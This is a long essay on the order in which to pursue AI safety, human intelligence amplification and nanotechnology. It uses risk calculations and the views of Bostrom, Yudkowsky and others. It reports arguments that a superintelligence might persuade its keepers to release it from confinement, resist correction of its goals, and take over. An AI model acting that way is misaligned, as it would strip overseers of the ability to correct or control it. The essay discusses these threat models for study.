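# Which should come first: AI safety, human enhancement or space settlement

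## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to pass the present limits of human biology, so as to live longer, think better and feel better. Its followers in the 1990s, many of whom met on a few internet mailing lists, wanted rejuvenation medicine, sharper minds, space settlement and superintelligence all at the same time. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Progress towards one of these goals seemed to help with the others. For instance, a superintelligence could work out how to stop ageing, and cleverer people could design a superintelligence sooner.

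The wishes could also conflict, since a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might kill everyone before rejuvenation or space settlement came to anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his *Existential Risks* (2002) catalogues ways humanity could come to ruin. It lists sudden disasters roughly in order of probability, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to hasten superintelligence, but he changed course within a few years and now argues that nobody should build one until somebody knows how to control it. This circle did much of the early work on AI safety technology, meaning methods for making AI systems do what people intend and for checking that they do. It also asked which technology humanity should develop first if it is going to develop several that are powerful enough to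 end it.

Transhumanists never agreed on an answer. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led Humanity+, as the association is now called, thinks the danger of extinction from AI is small and the benefits are large. Others accept that the danger is large but would build AI anyway, because it might produce a century's worth of medical discoveries in a decade and because someone less careful may build it if they hold off. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has reasoned roughly this way. A few people regard the replacement of humanity by machines as a natural next stage of evolution, and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes a possible future in which machines without consciousness replace people, leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth. Effective accelerationists,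 whose best-known ally is the investor Marc Andreessen, want technology in general to develop faster.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite position, calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. But as Bostrom observed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), even they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to steer the world through the transition. Many of these people want similar long-term outcomes, and much of their disagreement is about what should come first.

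### What "first" can mean

"AI safety should come first" can mean three different things. It can mean that methods for controlling a superintelligence should exist before the superintelligence does (order of arrival). It can mean that the next million dollars, or the next gifted graduate, should go to AI safety ahead of gene editing or rockets (order of funding). Or it can mean that people should not use a technology, even once they can build it, until something else is ready (order of use).

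Bostrom's 2002 paper makes a claim of each kind. On arrival, he wants superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. On funding, he sees a strong case for pursuing intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as vigorously as possible. On use, he imagines a laboratory that has just built a general assembler, a machine that makes objects to atomic precision. He argues that states should limit what anyone does with it, by force as a last resort, until defences against self-replicating robots are in place.

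Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Suppose that settling Mars takes a century and building superintelligence takes ten years. Superintelligence then arrives first whatever anyone does, but that alone is no reason to move money out of rocketry. Or suppose that AI is the greatest danger, but that AI safety already has more money than people able to spend it well. The next dollar might then do more good elsewhere. Holding a technology back takes laws, inspections and treaties, which a research grant can't buy. Bostrom's 2026 paper proposes different speeds for developing AI and deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under many of the paper's assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and then to pause briefly before full deployment.

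Writers often conflate the three. Most often, they argue that because AI could kill everyone soonest, AI safety should get the next grant. That follows only if the grant would change the outcome more there than anywhere else. Many people who expect superintelligence hold a view that would support this premise. They think humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and then use AI to solve all its other problems. If so, nearly everything else can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 longtermist paper (longtermists give great weight to the far future), argues against this all-or-nothing view and for much broader preparation. If its argument holds, knowing which danger will arrive first is not enough to decide what to fund first.

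### What counts as a danger, and to whom

Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify, but even a terrible world war would not if the survivors rebuilt.

The word "potential" makes this definition broader than it looks. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A safe and pleasant world that permanently gave up advanced technology would therefore count as a failure. That is a value judgment, and it rules out "build none of these things" before the comparison starts. Bostrom supports it by comparing humanity to a rocket. A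 rocket can last a long time on the launch pad or in deep space, but in midair it is burning fuel, and throttling back to hover only delays the crash. Bostrom thinks humanity is in midair. Someone who prefers to stop would argue that a civilisation could land again and live well on the ground.

A superintelligent system would outperform the best people in many fields, including science, diplomacy and investing. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In 2002, Bostrom gave an example of how alignment could fail even if the machine were neither malicious nor stupid. A superintelligence's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

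Delay affects two kinds of risk differently. A state risk builds up the longer the world stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as an example. Without a way to deflect them, the chance that one will have hit Earth grows every year. If the yearly risk is a constant h, the chance of disaster within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, which comes to about 9.5% over a century.

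A step risk, also called a transition risk, is the one-off danger of passing from one condition to another, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting does not automatically change this risk. Delay helps if people use the time to make the transition safer, but they remain exposed to state risks in the meantime. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares this position to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who may die while waiting for surgery or on the operating table, and who might find a better surgeon next year.

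The distinction is less clear in practice. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that superintelligence may come through a long series of advances and deployments, with no single launch. If dozens of laboratories each take a risk every few months for ten years, the danger of the "step" grows with time, much as the danger from asteroids does.

People can also agree on all the risks and still disagree about what to do, because they count different people. Those who take a person-affecting view judge a choice by its effects on people who exist now, while those who take an impersonal view count all the value it leads to, including the lives of people not yet born. One example is a ten-year delay of superintelligence that cuts the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. About 170,000 people die every day, so some 620 million would die during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might have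 saved many of them. One per cent of the people now alive is only about 80 million, so the delay seems to do them more harm than good. On the impersonal view, future lives count too. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, a billion people on Earth for a billion years, comes to 10^16 lives, and one per cent of that is 100 trillion. The comparison is crude, since it counts lives instead of years of life and assumes that superintelligence would stop most deaths at once. But 100 trillion is more than a million times 80 million, and correcting for such simplifications won't close that gap.

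### Changing the sequence

The standard proposal for influencing the order in which technologies arrive is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first. Bostrom introduced it in 2002 as a response to the weakness of bans. He reasoned that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does a little harm, but a single breach of a ban on robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. People can still affect how fast each technology arrives, and potentially the order.

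For nanotechnology, this means deploying defences before many independent powers can attack, because a secret is very hard to take back once many know it. For biotechnology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considers superintelligence dangerous but still wants it early, because it would help with other dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. The main exception he allows is that nanotechnology might have to come sooner if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading (copying human minds into computers), because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

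Both halves of the proposal have weak points. Law and public feeling can reduce a technology's commercial potential. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, for example, and no cloning industry has grown up, so bans may work better than Bostrom thought. Sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones is also harder than his examples suggest. He treats work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, but counts it as an advantage when a country "we identify as responsible" does it, and every government considers itself responsible.

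Bostrom later gave a more general reason to think about sequence, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that even if nobody funds a capability directly, general improvements in instruments and understanding will eventually make it achievable with very little effort or open an indirect route to it.

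He gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. One can also accept the conjecture and expect research to stop, for instance because civilisation collapses. But if the conjecture is roughly true, a campaign against a dangerous technology only delays it, and the value of the delay depends on what people prepare in that time. The question is then what humanity should have before the technology arrives, rather than whether humanity should ever have it.

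The conjecture does not imply that whatever can happen will happen soon. People apparently flew paper lanterns on hot air before the year 200, but the first manned balloon did not go up until 1783. As Bostrom points out, having a capability also does not determine what people do with it, or whether they use it at all. An AI company may defend its work by calling superintelligence inevitable, but the conjecture gives it no reason to build superintelligence this decade.

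Order also matters for things other than inventions. In 2013 Bostrom treated technology, insight and coordination as separate dimensions of progress, and suggested that a civilisation might be doomed if it gained certain technological capabilities before it had enough insight and coordination. He pictures discoveries as balls that humanity draws from an urn. A "black ball" would be a discovery that lets almost anyone cause enormous harm, with no effective defence. Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to need rare and expensive material. Because insight and coordination may need to come before some technologies, proposals to make people wiser or kinder belong in the same comparison as proposals to build machines.

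### AI in December 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. They filled 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and came from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. However, when Hong (2026), in *How good are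 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two and four other models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, none met its standard for an employee. The same month Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means a world in which AI systems make the decisions and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, and at about 10% for the next year alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

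These are one person's estimates, though that person is well placed to make them. If they are even roughly right, any plan that takes decades to work, such as raising a generation of genetically enhanced researchers, must also include a way to hold AI back for most of that time.

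## Safe superintelligence before nanotechnology and engineered pathogens

The direct case for putting AI safety first has three steps. If humanity dies out, all its other aims fail. If people build a superintelligence with the wrong goals, they will probably not get a chance to correct it. A superintelligence with the right goals can help with most of what else they want, including protection from other dangerous technologies.

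Few people dispute the first step. The astronomer Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls it a trivial insight that no future of any kind is possible unless people manage existential risks. Bostrom made a rule of thumb of the same idea in 2002. The rule, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He thought it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%, and added that even 1% would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. (His essay "Astronomical Waste" later measured the stakes in the lives that space settlement would make possible.)

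Being a precondition does not make something a priority, though. Novelists need breathable air, but they don't work on the air supply, because it is not in doubt. Survival deserves effort to the extent that it is in doubt and the effort would improve the odds. The first step also doesn't single out AI, since someone who accepts it could just as well spend a career on pandemics.

Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), gives a reason to single out AI. People who never aged would still eventually die in accidents, and Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in the same position. To have an even chance of surviving another million years, it would need to keep its total extinction risk below about one in 1.4 million per year. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but with close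 calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Yudkowsky doubts that human institutions can ever do much better. He therefore sees smarter-than-human intelligence as the way to end this long exposure to risk, though he also thinks it is probably the most dangerous single risk humanity faces. The argument shows why one might want superintelligence eventually, but it gives little reason to hurry, since a species that needs help within a million years has time to spend a few decades preparing.

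### Why a mistake might be permanent

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could defeat any attempt to interfere with its top goal. Running it on an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside might not help, because it could persuade its keepers to let it out. It would also have a reason to keep its original goal, because an agent judges its options by its current goals and would not adopt a new goal if doing so made the current one less likely to be achieved. A machine built to make paperclips would resist a correction that made it care about people, and a friendly machine would stay friendly for the same reason.

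*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing extreme suffering, argues that influencing AI's goals could be an unusually durable way of doing good. AI may well be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, so the goals people give it could shape the world for a very long time. The essay addresses both altruists who hope for a utopia and want above all to prevent extinction, and those who care most about avoiding futures with vast amounts of suffering. Both groups have a reason to work on AI. This makes the case stronger than one based on survival alone, because someone unmoved by human extinction may still want to prevent a permanent bad future.

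Bostrom limits the argument about keeping goals to agents with a definite top goal. Humans often have no such goal, and he allows that the reasoning may not hold for them. In 2003 he recommended that programmers write an explicit goal into the machine. The developers of today's language models don't write one; they train the models on large amounts of text and then on feedback, and nobody can open a file and read a model's top goal. Such systems may be easier to correct than a paperclip maker, or merely harder to predict. Bostrom also thought that the last stretch, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years. If it takes years, people will have more chances to notice that something is wrong. A failed superintelligence could plausibly be beyond correction, but Bostrom's argument doesn't establish this for every kind of system. Plausibility may be enough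 for a decision about priorities, since precautions can be worthwhile even when failure is unlikely.

The third step rests on what a well-designed superintelligence could do. Bostrom expects it to develop quickly any technology that people can now foresee. He lists the elimination of ageing and disease, space travel with self-reproducing probes, the copying of minds into computers, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Nearly everything the transhumanists wanted is on the list, so for them safe superintelligence is a shortcut as well as a safeguard. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, from an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, offers a homelier picture. Children lost in a wood full of wolves and bears might be better off with guns than without, but it is a tough call. A properly built AI would be more like sending them an adult. (Some writers would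 rather send cleverer humans first, which is the alternative that the next section takes up.)

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts the benefits but draws the opposite lesson. His *Don't worry about superintelligence* (2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. He puts unfriendly superintelligence in the first group and concludes that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. This would be a good reply if the outcome were very improbable, but Paul Christiano, one of the people who have worked hardest on a solution, puts the odds at about a coin flip. It may also be reasonable to expect a solution only because many people are looking for one. If so, that expectation is not a reason to give the search less priority.

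### Bostrom's argument from order

Molecular nanotechnology would build objects atom by atom, using machines that could also copy themselves. In 2002 Bostrom ranked its deliberate misuse as the most likely cause of sudden human extinction, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. Robots the size of bacteria could destroy the biosphere by feeding on organic matter. He expected such robots to be considerably easier to build than a defence against them. He also expected them to be hard to regulate, because making them would not require rare isotopes or large factories. Even with defences against terrorists, states might race to build nanotechnological weapons, and each might see an advantage in striking first.

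The same paper argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, and Bostrom restated the argument in 2003. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk whatever else it does. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce or remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence too. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

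He thought a superintelligence would help partly by making research much faster, which would shorten the dangerous period between nanotechnology's first destructive replicators and the first adequate defences. Yudkowsky's chapter argues for the same order by comparing how much each technology would help people deal with the other. He thought that success with AI would help considerably with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would produce enormously powerful computers, making it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a safe one. Yudkowsky's early email *Re: No nanotech before AI* adds a military worry that doesn't depend on runaway replicators. Automated diamond manufacturing would be enough to give a country superior fighter jets, and he expected mass-produced nuclear weapons not long afterwards.

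How much the order matters depends on how close nanotechnology is, and the people who first made the argument misjudged this badly. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003. He wrote that, with so little time left, he was not being picky about what kind of superintelligence he would accept. The war did not happen, and as of December 2026 no laboratory has a general assembler, while AI models are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. AI is coming before nanotechnology, as Bostrom wanted, although nobody arranged it. If people had followed the 1999 advice, they would have accepted a more dangerous AI in order to have it sooner,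 all to avoid a threat that did not exist.

The post also makes fun of the calculations sometimes used to support such advice. It multiplies 10^52 possible future lives by a 10^-40 chance of saving them by rushing AI. The result is a trillion lives, which at $3,000 per life makes the project worth $3 quadrillion. The mock grant application that follows asks for only $1 million a year. The joke about tiny invented probabilities works well, and it is a fair warning about how much an enormous future can be used to justify. It has less force against an argument that uses probabilities of 10% or 20%, because a danger that likely deserves attention regardless of the size of the future.

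By the time he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was much less keen on "as soon as possible". In the book, he restates the principle of differential technological development and still prefers superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. It would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. He holds this view largely because he considers the state risks of waiting small compared with the step risk of AI.

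*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book by researchers in Karlsruhe, sets out one consideration on the other side. Society will prepare seriously only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early begins with more primitive technology and takes longer to succeed, which gives society longer to prepare. Whatever its merit in 2014, this argument supports starting the effort, which has now happened, and gives no reason to finish quickly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is compatible with wanting AI before nanotechnology, as long as nanotechnology isn't due before 2040.

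### An illustrative calculation

Bostrom's argument can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers, though nobody has measured the actual risks. Suppose that building the first superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk, and that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate the nanotechnology risk. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both risks, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

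The comparison assumes that AI is equally dangerous in either order. But if nanotechnology comes first, alignment researchers could use the extra years before AI arrives. If the AI risk after this delay is *a*, developing nanotechnology first gives a survival probability of 0.9 × (1 − *a*), which is better than 80% if *a* is below about 11%. The extra time would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half to make up for facing nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help.

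Waiting also adds risk, because other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics continue in the meantime. If they carry a yearly risk *h* and the delay lasts *T* years, the probability of survival when nanotechnology comes first falls to 0.9 × (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *a*). The results for a twenty-year delay are as follows.

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Chance of surviving them for 20 years | AI risk must fall from 20% to below |
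|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.5% | 90.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 81.8% | impossible |

At a yearly risk of 1%, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would arrive too late to make up for the risk built up during the wait. At 0.1%, the rate the Stern Review assumed for human extinction, waiting adds much less risk.

People could also delay AI by twenty years during which nanotechnology does not arrive either, which may be closer to the real choice in 2026. They would then face only the other dangers during the delay. With a yearly risk of 0.1% from those dangers, the delay improves the odds of survival if it lowers the AI risk from 20% to below 18.4%, a small reduction for twenty years of research. With a yearly risk of 1%, the AI risk would have to fall to about 2%, which would be very hard to achieve. So the same assumptions that favour AI before nanotechnology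 can also favour a long delay before AI, depending mostly on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. The calculation counts only survival. Models of the best launch date, which a later section covers, also count the people who would die of old age or disease during a delay.

### Whether safe AI would remove the other dangers

These results depend heavily on the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate the nanotechnology risk. If it removes only half of that risk, developing AI first gives a survival probability of 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and developing nanotechnology first is better if the delay reduces the AI risk to below about 16%. If aligned AI removes none of the nanotechnology risk, both orders give 72% when delay leaves the AI risk unchanged, and any reduction in AI risk from the delay favours developing nanotechnology first.

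*Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that AI does not automatically solve the most important problems first and "won't neutralize the new risks it creates by default". The order in which AI acquires its abilities may matter as much as which abilities it acquires. An AI that became good at designing pathogens a few years before AI was good at stopping them would be dangerous even if it did exactly what its users asked. The essay therefore recommends that the United States deliberately speed up defensive and beneficial technologies.

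A more basic difficulty is that aligned systems may serve people who are enemies. An article in the Foresight Institute's archives argues that nanotechnology and arms production fully automated by advanced AI pose the same danger. Rivals of roughly equal strength would each feel pressure to begin a massive build-up before the other, and once their forces were in close contact, the side that struck first would have an advantage. If two hostile governments each had an aligned superintelligence, this danger would remain and might arrive sooner.

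Bostrom avoids the problem by assuming that the first superintelligence would be unrivalled and would care about everybody. Such a system could keep anyone from releasing a destructive robot. But to prevent such acts anywhere in the world, it would need so much power that a mistake in its goals would be very hard to undo. The more thoroughly superintelligence removes other dangers, the more important it is to get it right, which strengthens the case for AI safety research and weakens the case for haste.

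The argument for developing safe superintelligence first applies less well to engineered pathogens than to nanotechnology, because the knowledge needed to make them is already spreading and nobody can postpone them until after superintelligence. In 2002, Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers published the work openly. Bostrom ranked a genetically engineered pathogen just below superintelligence as a cause of extinction, and thought nanomedicine might eventually end the threat.

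AI may well increase this danger before it reduces it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The second International AI Safety Report, published by a large group of experts in February 2026, treats such help as a serious concern and also notes that the same abilities are useful for medicine and vaccines. A model does not have to be superintelligent to guide a patient amateur through the hard parts of a laboratory procedure, while a vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone.

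The yearly risk *h* in the calculation is not constant. It rises as AI improves and falls only if defences catch up. This is a reason to hurry through the dangerous period to superintelligence mainly if the danwould keep growing during a pause. If AI is what raises the risk, holding AI at a given level also stops that part of the increase, provided that people can keep dangerous models from spreading. Some of the best protection against pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, is not AI safety work, and someone persuaded by the first step of the direct case has good reason to fund it now.

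### The Great Filter

The case so far assumes that the dangers before superintelligence are modest compared with superintelligence itself. Kenzi Amodei questioned this with an argument from astronomy, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises. There are around 10^22 stars within range of human instruments, and none shows any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. At least one step on the way from an ordinary star to such a civilisation must therefore stop almost everything that reaches it. This step is called the Great Filter. Humanity has been lucky if the filter is in the past, for instance at the origin of life, but will probably fail there if it is still ahead.

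A rogue superintelligence is a poor candidate for the Great Filter. If it killed its makers and then spread through the galaxy in search of resources, it would be as visible to astronomers as its makers would have been. And if an aligned superintelligence would make a civilisation safe, a filter in the future has to come before either kind of superintelligence exists. So people should worry less about AI and more about the dangers that come before it, including ones nobody has thought of.

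This still leaves open whether the filter lies ahead, but one way of reasoning about one's own existence suggests that it does. In one possible universe, a hundred planets produce creatures at humanity's present stage. In another, a million planets do, but nearly all of those creatures soon destroy themselves. On this reasoning, someone at that stage should multiply the odds of the second universe over the first by 10,000, because it contains more people in their position. Much of the conclusion depends on this inference, and philosophers disagree about whether it is legitimate.

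A commenter on the post replied that the known risks combined don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the filter is in the past. Another pointed out that an AI might destroy life on its own planet and never leave. Bostrom had considered the Great Filter in 2002 and found several past steps that could plausibly be the filter, among them the first self-replicating molecules, complex cells and sexual reproduction. He concluded that people could not learn much about their prospects from the argument, but that independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

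The argument has weakened over time too. Amodei's version also implies that AI is harder to build than it seems, because other civilisations apparently never got that far. If superintelligence is now only a few years away, a filter that comes before it has only those years left to take effect. An unknown danger could still do so, but it would have to stop nearly every civilisation, and do so very late in its development.

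This argument against worrying about AI raises the estimate of the state risk and lowers that of the step risk. It therefore favours funding work on pandemics and unknown dangers over work on AI safety. Because it makes waiting look more dangerous and AI less so, it also favours getting to superintelligence sooner, a conclusion that even someone who accepts the argument may not like.

### The objection to the whole programme

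Some critics reject the terms of the comparison. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many people in AI treat creating AGI as a goal that needs no defence. They trace the goal to transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements, for which TESCREAL is their acronym, and trace those movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, as developers can test one built for a defined task, so engineers have no way to deliver "safe AGI". They want researchers to build tools with defined purposes. On this view, asking whether safe superintelligence should come before nanotechnology overlooks the possibility that nobody should build superintelligence.

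The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), his attack on Silicon Valley's space and AI ambitions. Ćirković quotes him as saying that "technology can't heal the world" and that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions.

Ćirković's review is hostile throughout. He mainly argues that existential risk studies are not an optional part of some ideology, because any future, including the one Becker prefers, depends on avoiding extinction. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligent AI as a fantasy while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. And he thinks the division between social and technological solutions is too sharp, since institutions are also tools.

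The charge of contradiction is weak. A city can forbid an alchemist to boil mercury in the street without believing that he will make gold, and companies can likewise do harm in pursuit of something they will never achieve. The point about survival is sound, but it supports less than it may seem to. Ćirković dismisses the idea that AI will exterminate humanity as "unsupported nonsense". He worries instead about supervolcanoes, pandemics from synthetic biology and runaway climate change. He accepts the first step of the direct case but rejects the second, so his view can't be cited in support of putting AI safety first.

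Gebru and Torres have a stronger point about who gets to set the goal. Bostrom's claim that humanity must take the gamble of superintelligence "no matter what" is partly a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and the people who repeat it are often the ones doing what it predicts. A critic who regards the whole project as a mistake still has to decide what to do while it continues. The companies are building more capable systems every few months, and methods for controlling and testing those systems protect people who never wanted them built. A critic can support work on these methods without sharing any transhumanist hopes. By contrast, Bostrom's 2003 recommendation to build superintelligence as soon as possible makes sense only to someone who thinks it is coming anyway and would be worth having.

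## Raising human intelligence before building superintelligence

AI safety can only come first if somebody is able to do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment has a solution, but that people as they are now have little chance of finding it in time. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose starting with a worldwide halt to advanced AI. Biologists would then find ways to produce people more capable than today's best scientists, and those people would have years or decades to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. The middle step is usually called human intelligence amplification, which covers any method that makes people considerably more intelligent.

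Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists. Believing that you can turn lead into gold ought to feel different from being able to do it, but the alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. Most sciences survive such mistakes because researchers can try again. There might be no second attempt after a failed superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers whose confidence in an idea is good evidence that it will work. Their model is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. This hope depends more on judgement than on raw cleverness, and they offer no evidence that the two keep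 rising together at the top of the range.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Ordinary people would also have trouble checking an enhanced genius's answer, but Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be more reason to trust enhanced people's motives, because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

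They say it is very uncertain whether raising human intelligence would work, but present it as the most promising of several things to try after a halt. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that even people well past Einstein's level probably couldn't build a safe superintelligence quickly under the pressure of an arms race. Another page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which asks biologists and funders to get in touch, gives two further reasons for the plan. Smarter people might design better treaties and institutions, and faster human science would weaken the excuse for rushing to build AI.

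### Muehlhauser's doubts in 2013

Luke Muehlhauser wrote a quick assessment of the idea in 2013, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. He listed five considerations and leaned against the plan.

Muehlhauser thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could make AI safe in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier task of building an unsafe AI. He therefore doubted that raising human intelligence was essential. It would be essential if only a large team with IQs above 200 could build a safe AI, while people in the 130 to 170 range could build an unsafe one with a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error. If people in that range failed to make AI safe, he would suspect a shortage of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves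 much with IQ above about 140. For the same reason, he did not expect cleverer people to be much more likely to recognise the danger of AI and behave sensibly.

Safety researchers might also keep the method secret and use it only on themselves. Muehlhauser thought this would be "awfully hard" unless the treatment had a side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only people devoted to the cause would accept. He agreed that amplification would make insight matter more in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge, but doubted that this would change the final outcome.

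The remaining consideration, which decided the matter for Muehlhauser, was that a powerful way to amplify human intelligence would probably spread widely and speed up science and economic growth in general. More growth means more computing power and more experiments, which may help people who build AI by trial and error more than people who need to understand it before they build it. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth has a better chance.

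A halt on AI would remove much of this worry by ending the race that he thought growth would speed up. But his estimate of 50 to 150 years also weakens the case for amplification. If ordinary researchers could do the work during a halt that began in 2027, they would finish between 2077 and 2177. Amplification might bring that date forward by some decades, which would be valuable, but this is a weaker claim than that the problem is hopeless without it. A commenter on Muehlhauser's sketch made a good counterargument, that what matters is how often a team is right when it believes its AI is safe, and a cleverer team might be right more often even if both teams could eventually build a safe AI.

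### Benson-Tilsen for and against

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has written the fullest treatment of the question, under the name tsvibt. He worked on alignment for about a decade, partly at MIRI, and now promotes human intelligence amplification (HIA). He gives the case for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and the case against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which lists anything that might plausibly change his mind, including arguments he thinks are false. He assumes throughout that anyone who wants the technology can have it, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be impractical and unjust.

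Benson-Tilsen argues for raising human intelligence using the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose a bias towards the status quo. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI. It would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

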